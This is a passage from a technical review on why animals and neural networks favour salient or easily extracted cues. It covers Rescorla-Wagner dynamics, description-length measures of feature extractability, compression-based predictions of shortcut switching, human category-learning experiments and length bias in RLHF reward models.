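| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | almost 0 |

The strengths are averages over random trial orders, and the error column is calculated from those averages. During the fast phase, both strengths rise, which removes most of the error. During the slow phase, the light loses strength and the tone gains it, while their sum barely changes. The tone becomes stronger than the light after about 620 trials, when 97% of the original error is already gone. Someone who watched only the total error might well have stopped training long before then.

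The slow phase is slow because the light regains most of the strength it loses. Each unrewarded trial removes 4% of the light's strength, and the next few rewarded trials make up the loss, with 80% of the gain going to the light and 20% to the tone. Since a tenth of trials are unrewarded, the tone gains about 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.0008 of the light's strength per trial, which suggests a time constant of 1,250 trials. The exact figure is a little higher because the rewarded trials never quite make up the whole loss.

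Doubling the light's salience to 0.8 would shorten the slow phase slightly, to about 1,220 trials, although the light would begin that phase with a larger share. Halving the tone's salience would lengthen it to about 2,450. How long a shortcut persists therefore depends more on the salience of the alternative than on the salience of the shortcut. It also depends on how often the shortcut fails. If the light appeared alone on only 1% of trials, the slow phase would have a time constant of about 12,600 trials.

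Rescorla and Wagner would have predicted an even slower change. According to Hoppe and colleagues, they originally set the learning rate for unrewarded trials at half the rate for rewarded ones. In this example, that would lengthen the slow phase to about 2,590 trials without changing the final result.

In a linear learner that minimises squared error, salience affects how much the learner relies on each cue only if the cues are fully redundant or training stops early. Adding a penalty on large weights would also make salience matter, because a faint cue needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. With noisy data, the learner may use both cues instead of only the better one, but there is still a single best fit unless the cues are redundant, and its predictions don't depend on the sizes of the inputs.

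Animals may normally stop short of the end point of learning, which Hoppe and colleagues describe as an abstraction that a learner in a changing environment probably never reaches. In their simulations, a cue's frequency affects its strength early in training, but competition between cues later cancels this effect. If an animal's surroundings change every few hundred trials, salience could dominate its behaviour throughout its life, even if the animal learns exactly as the formula describes.

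### Why nonlinear networks keep the bias

Nonlinear networks can favour an available feature even after long training on data that should have corrected this preference. Hermann's comparison of activation functions tests this well because its two features each had a predictivity of 0.9, but the shortcut had 32 times the amplitude and so, by the rule above, 1,024 times the salience. The features sometimes disagreed, so they were not redundant, and the best classifier would use them equally. With the same data and starting weights, Hermann and colleagues found a larger shortcut bias in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones, and their theorems for idealised wide networks support the same conclusion.

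Simply adding a layer can make a salient cue more dominant. Suppose each cue passes through its own hidden unit, with one weight $u_i$ into the unit and another, $v_i$, out of it. The cue's contribution is then $V_i = u_i v_i x_i$, and for small steps gradient descent gives

$$\Delta V_i \approx \eta \, x_i^2 \,(u_i^2 + v_i^2)\,(r - v)$$

The term in the middle works like a salience that grows with learning, because a cue's weights get larger as the network learns about it. Mackintosh's theory of attention has a similar feedback loop, in which animals pay more attention to a cue that predicts well. If two redundant cues have inputs of 2 and 1 and all the weights start at 0.01, the Rescorla-Wagner rule divides the strength 80:20, but adding the extra layer gives the stronger cue 99.3%.

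This calculation explains why one cue may gain nearly all the weight, but not why the bias persists when the cues are no longer redundant. The network in the calculation still computes a linear function, and enough training on informative data would correct the bias, so nonlinear units must contribute to its persistence. Teney and colleagues connect the preference for simple functions to ReLU activations. The Rescorla-Wagner account of animal learning has no counterpart to the choice of activation function.

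Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. A network that starts with small weights first learns the patterns that explain most of the data, and it may stop representing the others. A feature it no longer represents produces almost no activity in the hidden layer, so it generates only weak gradients and is hard to recover. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, by contrast, the tone's salience never falls, and the tone gains strength whenever food arrives unexpectedly in its presence.

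The amount of data can also change the preference in a way the linear rule doesn't predict. Marty and colleagues, who treat learning as compression, find that more data can rule out a simple shortcut, but that limiting the data can stop a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable in other settings.

### What gradient descent leaves out in animals

The equivalence concerns a formula that describes real animals only roughly. For example, it fails for backward blocking, which Gershman discusses, where an experimenter rewards two cues together and then rewards the first one alone. The response to the second cue falls, although that cue never appeared in the second phase. Under the rule above, the response should not change, because an absent cue has an input of zero.

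Gershman explains the effect with a Kalman filter, a model that also tracks how uncertain each strength is and how the uncertainties are related. The model stores the information that the two strengths must add up to the reward, so raising one lowers the other. A network could reach a similar result without storing this information if its training mixed both kinds of trial. Neural network training often does this, whereas an animal meets its trials in order.

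Salience in animals can also depend on the outcome. Foree and LoLordo's pigeons favoured a light when the outcome was food and a tone when it was shock. An input has the same size whichever outcome follows, so $x_i^2$ cannot produce this reversal. Perhaps some connections between particular cues and outcomes are strong from the start, as Ceballo suggested for mothers and their pups' calls. In a network, that would be a difference in the starting weights rather than the inputs.

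### Simple rules first, in people and in networks

*From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people and networks on the same problem. In the study, 87 people learned to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, each of which had two possible values. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but misclassified some bees. People saw all eight bees in each of 48 blocks. The researchers also trained small networks, with 20 ReLU units in one hidden layer, on an abstract version of the problem.

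Both people and networks first learned the bees that a single-feature rule classified correctly. To measure the complexity of the rule in use, the researchers calculated its sensitivity, the number of features that would each change the answer if flipped. A rule that calls every bee good has a sensitivity of 0. A rule based on one feature has a sensitivity of 1, and a rule that depends on whether the count of some feature value is odd has a sensitivity of 3. Average sensitivity rose during learning in both groups. (For people, the researchers had to infer the rule from each person's choices with a statistical model.)

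The early rule also seemed to affect how people classified bees after training, when the researchers hid one feature of each bee and gave no feedback. People who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied on it more in this test, even though they had mastered the full task by then. The analysis covers only 20 people, and the paper reports no such test for networks.

Learning the simple rule first is weak evidence of a shared cause if that rule also gets the most answers right, because any learner that reduces its errors quickly would start with it. The task in the group's 2026 study helps to separate simplicity from predictivity. A single feature, such as the wings, correctly classified six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

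In this task, a rule based on the wings alone classifies six of the eight bugs correctly. So does a rule based on whether the wings and body pattern match, whether the wings and antennae match, or whether an odd number of the three features take a certain value, provided the labels are the right way round. A learner that chose rules only by how well they predict the labels would have no reason to start with the wings. The four rules make different mistakes, and only the wings rule gets both exceptions wrong.

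People and networks both wrongly applied the wings rule to its exceptions. Among the 63 people who saw the bugs in mixed order, accuracy on the exceptions was 44% in the first block, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. Rubruck and colleagues trained one network on each person's exact sequence of trials. In all 63 networks, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance, reaching an average low of 34% during the first half of training.

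The Rescorla-Wagner formula cannot fully learn this task if the three features are its only cues. Its best prediction uses the wings alone, so it would always get the exceptions wrong. Theorists can add combinations of features as extra cues, but each combination above predicts the label as well as the wings do. For the formula to learn the wings first, theorists would have to choose lower saliences for the combinations. The network learns the wings first without such a setting, which makes it the better explanation here.

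The similarity in learning curves is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the networks' learning rate and internal noise, and added random lapses, to match human accuracy. They then made a more demanding comparison with 1,027 new people. Before the bug task, one group learned a different set of bugs using a single feature, and another learned a rule that required two features together. The networks did the same, with only their lapse rates changed from the earlier settings.

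Single-feature training left the networks' hidden activity with essentially one dimension (a score of 1.09, compared with 2.93 after the two-feature rule). Rubruck and colleagues predicted that these learners would benefit more from a curriculum that started with rule-following bugs and gradually introduced exceptions. In networks, the curriculum raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after single-feature training and by 1.8 points after two-feature training. When the researchers froze the hidden layer, the earlier training no longer made a difference, so the effect depended on how the networks had come to represent the bugs.

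People showed the same pattern. After single-feature training, 41.7% of people mastered both the rule and its exceptions by the last block without the curriculum, compared with 78.8% with it. After two-feature training, the figures were 51.4% and 73.4%. The researchers did not measure brain activity, but people whose reaction times suggested a narrower focus on one feature during the earlier task benefited more from the curriculum. The evidence for a common mechanism is therefore good in networks but indirect in people.

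People and networks clearly differed in one respect. In the first experiment, with 207 people, the curriculum improved people's accuracy on both the ordinary bugs and the exceptions, whereas the networks became 2.4 points less accurate on the ordinary bugs. That loss disappeared after an extra block with the usual mixture, which suggests that the many late exceptions had temporarily overwritten some of what the networks had learned.

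### When people ignore the better cue

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, found a much larger difference. They asked people to sort pictures of objects into five categories. Each object was built from coloured patches that formed four short bars and one long one. The arrangement of the bars gave each category its own shape, and a second feature also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, this feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

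Each experiment had 25 participants and 300 training trials. The researchers compared the participants with ResNet50, an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Some test pictures kept the shape but not the second feature, some did the reverse, and some combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another.

| Second feature | People, when both features were always right | People, when shape was right 80% of the time |
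|---|---|---|
| One patch | Shape | Shape |
| Colour of one bar | Shape | Shape |
| Average patch size | Shape | Shape |
| Colour of whole object | 12 used shape, 13 used colour | 7 used shape, 18 used colour |

In the first three experiments, people who saw only the second feature did no better than chance, even when it was more reliable than shape. The network favoured the second feature when both were fully reliable, and used it almost exclusively when shape became less reliable. It still relied on the second feature after earlier training that encouraged it to use shape, even when the researchers then trained only its last layer.

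This doesn't show that networks always choose the most predictive feature. ResNet50 already preferred the second feature when the two were equally predictive, so that feature was probably also more available to the network. Making it more predictive then favoured the same choice. In Shah's experiments, small networks relied completely on the easy feature even though it was less reliable. The versions with earlier shape training come closest to a fair test because that training weakened the network's initial preference, and in those versions predictivity did change the result.

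The amount of training also differed. People had 300 trials, while the network went through its 2,000 training pictures until its error stopped falling. Since a salient cue has its greatest advantage early in training, people might have switched from shape to the better feature with more trials. Malhotra and colleagues accept that this could happen in some of their tasks, but point out that neither the network nor their ideal statistical learner predicts such a switch.

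The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that a more salient feature can lead early in training even if it is missing from some trials. With a salience of 0.4 for shape and 0.1 for the other feature, β = 0.1, and shape missing from 20% of trials, shape leads for about 300 trials before the other feature overtakes it. But the rule gives the two features roughly equal strengths by then, whereas people had learned nothing measurable about the other feature. To match that result, the other feature's salience would have to be close to zero.

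Malhotra and colleagues ran a further experiment that tested this, although they did not design it to. They removed the shapes, leaving only one useful feature, and trained people for 500 trials. Accuracy reached 98.7% for the colour of the whole object and 52.4% for patch size, where guessing would give 20%. It stayed at chance for the colour of one bar and for the single patch. The network learned all four features. Patch size therefore behaves like a weak cue that shape overshadows, since people could learn it alone but not alongside shape. Bar colour and the single patch were too hard for people to learn in 500 trials, so they did not really compete with shape.

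People could see and notice these features but still had difficulty learning them. In a pilot study, people could point to where a particular patch had been with an error of only about a quarter of its width. In another experiment, the researchers told people which feature to use, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money, but the ten people in each group still learned nothing about the single patch or bar. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that these features demand too much working memory, because a person would have to remember the colours of all five bars and compare them across pictures, whereas a network has no such limit.

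When shape and overall colour were equally reliable, people also tended to rely on just one of them, although the group average looked as if they were using both. The formula for redundant cues predicts that every learner will split its learning between the cues, so it fits the group average but not most individuals. A learner for which a cue's salience grows with use, like the two-layer network above, would come closer to matching individuals, because a small early advantage could decide which feature it ended up using.

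These experiments are consistent with a shared principle that learners favour cues they can extract easily, but which cues are easy depends on the learner. Overall shape is easy for a person with a lifetime of seeing objects, and one coloured patch is easy for a network that processes every part of an image at once. A ranking of cues by their salience to humans or animals therefore cannot replace a ranking by their availability to a network, which a developer has to measure on that network.

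## Can a network's reliance on a feature be predicted before training?

In small experiments with two or three known features, researchers can often predict which feature a network will rely on by measuring how easily the network learns each feature by itself and how often the easier feature points to the wrong label in the training data. These predictions are more accurate than those based only on how well each feature predicts the label. But researchers have to identify the candidate features first, and most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial data.

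### Measuring extractability in bits

A network can represent a useful feature and still ignore it. For example, researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, by training it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. It accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet other researchers could tell from BERT's internal activity who did what to whom, with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why a model would prefer a weaker feature, such as shared words.

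The 90% figure came from a *probe*, a classifier trained to detect one feature from a model's internal activity. A probe's accuracy shows whether the model represents the feature, but not how much training the probe needed to find it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measured that effort in bits.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, explain the counting with a sender and a receiver. Both have the same sentences and identical copies of a network, but only the sender knows which sentences contain the feature. The sender transmits these labels in batches, and after each batch both copies train on all the labels sent so far. A label costs few bits if the network already expects it. The total is the feature's *description length*:

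$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y_i$ of sentence $x_i$, after training only on earlier batches.

Suppose there are 800 sentences and two features, the presence of a certain word and a grammatical relation. The untrained network predicts labels at chance, so each label in the first batch takes one bit to encode.

| Labels sent | Word: probability of correct label | Word: bits | Grammar: probability of correct label | Grammar: bits |
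|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| Next 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.80 | 64 |
| Last 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Total | | 124 | | 244 |

The network eventually detects both features equally well, so final accuracy would not distinguish them. But the grammatical relation takes about twice as many bits because the network learns it more slowly. If the word is a shortcut and the grammatical relation is the *target* (the feature that determines the label), the target's *relative extractability* is 124/244, or about 0.5. A value below 1 means the shortcut is easier to extract.

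Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network on each feature, rather than a small probe on a frozen model, so they in effect measured how quickly the network learns a feature with no competition. Kamin did much the same when he trained separate groups of rats on the light and the noise. The measurement involves some training, but it comes before the training whose result the researchers want to predict.

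Extractability also depends on the sentences used to measure it. For BERT, sentence length was the easiest of four possible shortcuts to extract in one grammar task, at 28 bits, and the hardest of four in another, at 78 bits. A developer therefore can't apply a feature's extractability from one dataset to a new one.

### Predicting which features language models use

Lovering and colleagues began with an artificial task in which a small network assigned each sequence of ten numbers to one of two classes. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. In one version, the target was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to learn as the shortcut. In the other three, the target was a repetition, such as the first number matching the last.

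During training, the target and the shortcut usually appeared together or not at all. Counter-examples, sequences with the shortcut but not the target, ranged from 0% to 50% of the data. When the target was the number 1, the network made no errors once counter-examples reached 0.1% of the data. It kept making errors even when counter-examples were common if the target was a match between the first and last numbers.

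This is a weak test of a graded relationship, because the three repetition targets all had a relative extractability of 0.001 or 0.002. The paper recommends testing more features with a wider spread of values. Some of the description lengths also exceeded 200,000 bits, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a network, because the networks overfitted the small early batches and then predicted later labels badly.

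The main experiments used English sentences and four pre-trained language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. They also used an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time, which started with only pre-trained word vectors. All five networks learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The targets were three grammatical rules, such as subject-verb agreement, and the shortcuts included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words.

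Combining rules and shortcuts gave 20 datasets, each starting from 2,000 training sentences. The researchers measured accuracy with the F-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and averaged it for each dataset across all shares of counter-examples. They then calculated the rank correlation between the datasets' average F-scores and their extractability, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

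| Model | Shortcut bits ÷ target bits | Shortcut bits − target bits | Target bits alone | Shortcut bits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The four pre-trained language models did better the easier the target was relative to the shortcut. When the target was the easier of the two, they tended to use it even with no counter-examples. For instance, BERT needed 113 bits to learn whether a verb agreed with its subject and 305 to learn whether it agreed with the nearest noun. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks, and most of those required 50% counter-examples, so there was little variation to predict.

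Relative extractability wasn't always the best predictor. For T5, the target's difficulty alone predicted better, and the shortcut's difficulty hardly mattered. RoBERTa showed nearly the opposite pattern. The Rescorla-Wagner calculation in the previous section fits T5 but not RoBERTa, because the weaker cue's salience had more effect there on how long a shortcut lasted.

This study comes closer to an advance prediction than most. The measurement didn't depend on the model's final choice, and the ranking could have been wrong. It also predicted the results better than predictivity alone, which was the same for all 20 datasets at any fixed share of counter-examples and so couldn't predict differences between them. With no counter-examples, for instance, both features predicted every training label in every dataset. Probe accuracy, which researchers might have used instead, had no predictive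 power.

The correlations probably exaggerate how well the method would work elsewhere, though. The 20 datasets reuse three grammatical rules and a handful of shortcuts, so they are not 20 independent tests. The results also depend on the outcome measure. Lovering and colleagues first used the lowest share of counter-examples at which a model solved the task almost perfectly. With that measure, the correlation should be negative, because an easier target needs fewer counter-examples. It was −0.79 for BERT, −0.71 for RoBERTa and −0.55 for T5, but only −0.29 for GPT-2, which was not statistically significant.

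The study also doesn't show that extractability causes reliance. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the target easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses it more. Extractability measured after training may mean something different, since a model can represent a shortcut clearly without relying on it more. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods meant to stop models from using known shortcuts can make those shortcuts easier to extract.

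### The same test with reinforcement learning

Lovering's models learned from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model's outputs and adjusts the model to increase that reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability also predicts reliance in this setting.

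They gave GPT-2 the opening of a film review and asked it to continue the text. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text if it didn't. A separate sentiment classifier scored the text. As before, a shortcut usually appeared with the target, and they varied the share of prompts that contained only the shortcut.

| Target | Shortcut | Relative extractability of target | Counter-examples needed |
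|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, in second place | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, in first place | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

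The last column gives the share of counter-examples at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts with the shortcut alone. The order matches the prediction. The first and last rows give the clearest comparison because they swap the roles of the same two features. GPT-2 learned the hyphen easily when it was the target and was misled by it when it was the shortcut.

GPT-2 probably didn't learn to count spaces even with 50% counter-examples. Three-quarters of the training prompts then called for negative text, so a model could earn most of the reward by always writing negative text. Cruz and colleagues suggest this explanation for a sharp fall in reward on prompts that contained both features. If they are right, a high reward on shortcut-only prompts would show that GPT-2 had stopped using the hyphen, but not that it had started using the target instead.

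Training included no prompts with only the target, and GPT-2's results on them were mixed. More counter-examples helped when the target was a film's rating, but GPT-2 still failed on these prompts for most of the harder targets. It may have learned separate responses to the kinds of prompt it had seen, without learning which feature mattered.

A second set of four tasks, based on toxic language, supported the same conclusion, as did a set that used a small network and sequences of digits. Still, the language results come from only ten tasks, and the researchers excluded runs in which GPT-2 failed on prompts with neither feature. They consider this normal practice because developers rarely keep a model that training has not improved, but the predictions therefore apply only to training that mostly worked.

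Cruz and colleagues also built several of the tasks to produce extreme values. They chose the number of spaces, for example, because GPT-2 could barely extract it. Showing that a model prefers a hyphen is a fair test of the principle, but it is little evidence of how a model would choose between two features of moderate difficulty. GPT-2 was also learning to respond to a reward that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't test how a learned evaluator, such as a reward model trained on human preferences, comes to value a feature.

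### How the preferred feature changes as data grow

Extractability gives a ranking, but no indication of when the network will switch from one feature to another. Marty and colleagues provide one by treating learning as compression. To transmit *N* labels, a sender can first describe a model and then correct its mistakes. The expected total cost in bits is

$$J = L(p) + N \cdot \ell(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe model *p*, and $\ell(p)$ is the average number of bits needed per label once the receiver has the model. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the dataset. The theory predicts that a network will learn the model with the lowest total.

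Suppose a background identifies a bird correctly 90% of the time and takes 100 bits to describe. The bird's shape is right 99% of the time but takes 1,000 bits. A rule that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 99% of the time leaves 0.081. The two totals are equal when

$$N = \frac{1{,}000 - 100}{0.469 - 0.081} \approx 2{,}320$$

The background gives the shorter description when there are fewer than about 2,320 pictures, and the shape does when there are more. If the background were right 98% of the time instead, the crossover would be at about 14,800 pictures, because each picture would give less reason to switch to the shape.

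More data can also do harm. Suppose the pictures came from several cameras that each leave faint marks in the image. A rule that lists all the marks and what they imply about the bird takes 10,000 bits but predicts every training label. It will fail on pictures from a new camera.

| Pictures | Background | Shape | Camera marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **569** | 1,081 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,790 | **1,808** | 10,000 |
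| 200,000 | 93,900 | 17,159 | **10,000** |

The lowest total in each row is in bold. Shape has the lowest total only between about 2,320 and 111,000 pictures. The network uses a simple shortcut below that range and a complicated one above it. More data therefore help when the intended feature is the most accurate one available, but can do harm when it is only the simplest of the fairly accurate ones. A developer could in principle keep a network on the intended feature by limiting the data, but would need to know where the range ends.

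Marty and colleagues tested the theory by having a small network classify pictures of handwritten digits as below five or not. In one version, colour usually matched the correct label and the digit's shape always did. In another, shape matched the label 85% of the time, and colour indicated opposite labels in two equally common environments. A pattern along the edge of each picture identified its environment, so a network that memorised 100 such patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label.

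To estimate how hard each feature is to learn, the researchers shuffled all the other features and trained the same kind of network on increasing amounts of data. They added up the extra prediction error, which is larger for features the network learns more slowly. They then calculated the predicted crossover and compared it with the dataset size at which networks trained on the original pictures switched features. They counted a network as having switched when shuffling one feature began to reduce its accuracy more than shuffling the other.

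Predicted and observed crossover sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone wouldn't show. Making colour less reliable caused networks to switch to shape earlier, and adding more edge patterns delayed the switch away from shape, as the theory requires. The main discrepancy was that networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the theory assumes that each candidate model uses only one.

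This is the most precise advance prediction in the literature discussed here. It gives a number that could easily have been wrong, and it combines ease with predictivity instead of setting one against the other. It is not very practical, though, because every point on the cost curve requires training a new network from scratch. For these networks, training on the real data and seeing which feature they use would take much less compute. The method also requires a dataset in which the experimenter can shuffle each feature separately, which is easy with a painted digit but hard with, say, the politeness of a paragraph.

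### Why counter-examples and extractability trade off

The compression account may also explain Lovering's results. In one task where sentence length was the shortcut, BERT needed 443 bits to learn the target and 28 to learn length, a difference of 415. BERT should switch to the target when wrong predictions from using length alone add more than 415 bits.

Suppose that 4% of 2,000 sentences are counter-examples, and the rest are split equally between sentences with both features and sentences with neither. Length then predicts the wrong label for 80 of the 1,040 sentences that have the shortcut. Transmitting the labels of those 1,040 sentences takes about 407 bits, even with a code optimized for this error rate. The figure is about 142 bits at 1% counter-examples and about 752 at 10%. The predicted switch is therefore at about 4%.

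Lovering and colleagues did not make this rough calculation, which assumes that their description lengths are good estimates of each model's complexity. But it shows why a harder target needs more counter-examples, and it suggests that the difference between two description lengths should matter more than their ratio. In their results, the difference predicted better than the ratio for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, but slightly worse for RoBERTa.

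### The same rules in different networks

A rule's description length depends on the network as well as the data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on as little as one example and watched how they generalised. If the training example maps 3 to 6, a network could map 4 to 6 (the output never changes), 7 (add 3) or 8 (multiply by 2). All three rules fit the example, so any preference among them must come from the learner.

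The researchers presented such problems as strings of repeated symbols. After training on a single example with 20 input symbols and 40 output symbols, 94% of LSTM networks without an attention mechanism doubled the length of new inputs. After an example with 10 and 20, 95% of them added 10 to the length instead. Transformers and convolutional networks nearly always repeated the memorised output. In each case, the favoured rule also had the shortest description length. For the LSTMs that multiplied, the description length was 0.3 nats for multiplying and 25.4 for adding (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

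These results are less useful as predictions than they look. Kharitonov and Chaabouni transmitted the original training example first, so the network had already learned from it before they compared the rules. They point out that if all the remaining answers are transmitted in one batch, the description length is the trained network's prediction error under each rule. In that case, it measures a preference the network has already formed. The experiment does show that a single ranking of rules by simplicity can't be right for every network, or even for one network when its training data changes slightly.

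### Measuring availability from the kernel

Lim and colleagues use a measure that doesn't require training a network on each candidate feature. It starts from the neural tangent kernel, which records how a training step on one example changes the output on another. If *g* lists the label that a feature would assign to each example, and *K* is the kernel for those examples, the feature's availability is

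$$A = \frac{g^{\top} K g}{\lVert g \rVert^2 \, \lVert K \rVert}$$

High availability means the feature matches the patterns the network learns fastest. If a kernel has two patterns with eigenvalues of 10 and 1, a feature that matches the first has an availability of 0.995, and one that matches the second has 0.0995. Lim and colleagues calculated availability from 500 training images, and a developer could do the same before training.

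Lim and colleagues found that even linear networks can favour a feature shared by most of the training examples. This is compatible with Hermann's finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because Hermann gave the shortcut a larger signal in every example, while Lim and colleagues made it present in more examples. A linear network can adjust its weights to compensate for signal size, but its fit is still a compromise between examples when most of them support the same feature.

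The higher availability of the shortcuts in the bird and hair-colour photos is weak evidence that reliance can be predicted before training, because Lim and colleagues identified those shortcuts from trained networks' answers. The networks' preference for the shortcuts was also slight. On the bird photos, the network's answers matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82%.

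A comparison with photos of cats and dogs is more convincing. In the training set, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. For a network with random starting weights, the colour-based label had higher availability than the true label both early and late in training, and the network relied on colour. For a network pre-trained on a large image collection that included cats and dogs, the true label had higher availability, and the network relied more on the true label. The training photos were the same for both networks, so the reversal could not have been predicted from predictivity.

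In another experiment, the measure failed to identify a shortcut. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the bird photos by 40%, which made the backgrounds easier to rely on, and trained a network from random weights. By the end, the network's test answers were closer to the background than to the bird, even though the background had lower availability than the true label throughout.

The cause was a second shortcut. Most of the birds were landbirds, so the network could be right 78% of the time by calling every bird a landbird, and it learned to do that first. The true labels were closer to this uniform answer than the background labels were, which raised the true labels' availability. The network later came to rely on the background, which was right 95% of the time. Lim and colleagues conclude that availability may fail to detect a shortcut when a stronger or faster one is also present.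 Real datasets often contain several shortcuts, so this is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a complete ranking.

### Pre-training and larger models

Pre-training can change which features are easy, as it did for the cats and dogs. Under the compression account, this happens because a model that has already learned something about animals needs fewer extra bits to describe a rule based on them, so it can switch to that rule with less data.

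*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured description lengths in versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on different amounts of text. The number of bits needed to transmit the labels fell steadily as the amount of text grew. The number needed to describe the probe itself was generally lowest for a model with random weights, but only because the probe could learn almost nothing from it. A short probe description therefore indicates an easy feature only if the probe also predicts the labels well.

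Lovering and colleagues cite work by Warstadt and colleagues on how much text RoBERTa needs before it shifts from surface features to grammatical ones. A shortcut that is much easier than the target for a small model may have a smaller advantage in a model with more pre-training. The advantage could also grow, since pre-training may make the shortcut easier too.

The largest model in these prediction experiments was GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Cruz and colleagues found the expected relationship in this model too, but they lacked the hardware to measure its description lengths and used those of the smaller GPT-2 instead. This suggests that the ranking carried over between two closely related models, but it doesn't show that a ranking would carry over to another model family. Cruz and colleagues also caution against assuming that their findings apply to the most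 capable models.

Researchers still use description-length probes for purposes other than predicting what a model will learn. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses one to test whether a set of features can predict how an already trained language model answers.

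## Would these predictions have named response length?

Someone who examined the training data would probably have predicted that the reward models of 2023 would learn length as a shortcut, because the preferred answer tended to be the longer one in datasets of that time. The same reasoning works less well for later models, some of which penalise long answers. We don't know whether ease of extraction would also have predicted the length shortcut, because the studies described here did not measure ease of extraction before training.

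### From rewarding length to penalising it

Later papers usually trace the study of length bias to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which investigated length correlations in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) credits it with finding that length correlates with the preference labels in training data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites it for finding that reward models often favour longer answers even when those answers are no more helpful. So the bias was visible in both the data and the finished models, but in these accounts nobody had predicted it from the data beforehand.

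*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a short correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong solution (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). If length made no difference, a model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one was short or padded.

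| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish short correct solutions from wrong ones, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was long. The four newer models did the reverse. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

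The padded solutions may have contained new mistakes, since a language model wrote them. But deleting the direction in AllenAI-Llama-8B's internal activity that separates long solutions from short ones raised its accuracy on the long ones from 56.2% to 75.5%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from length or something that goes with it.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a standard reward model and two alternatives gave lower scores to longer maths solutions. This evidence is weaker because the study compared average scores across solutions of different lengths without rewriting any, and longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

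The sign of the bias can also change with the test, even for a single model. Fein and colleagues had the reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose slightly with length (a correlation of 0.13), although it had penalised padding in maths. AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores fell slightly (−0.06). But when answers to different prompts were pooled across a whole benchmark, all five models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. A prediction that a model will "favour length" therefore needs to specify the kind of prompt and whether the answers being compared respond to the same prompt.

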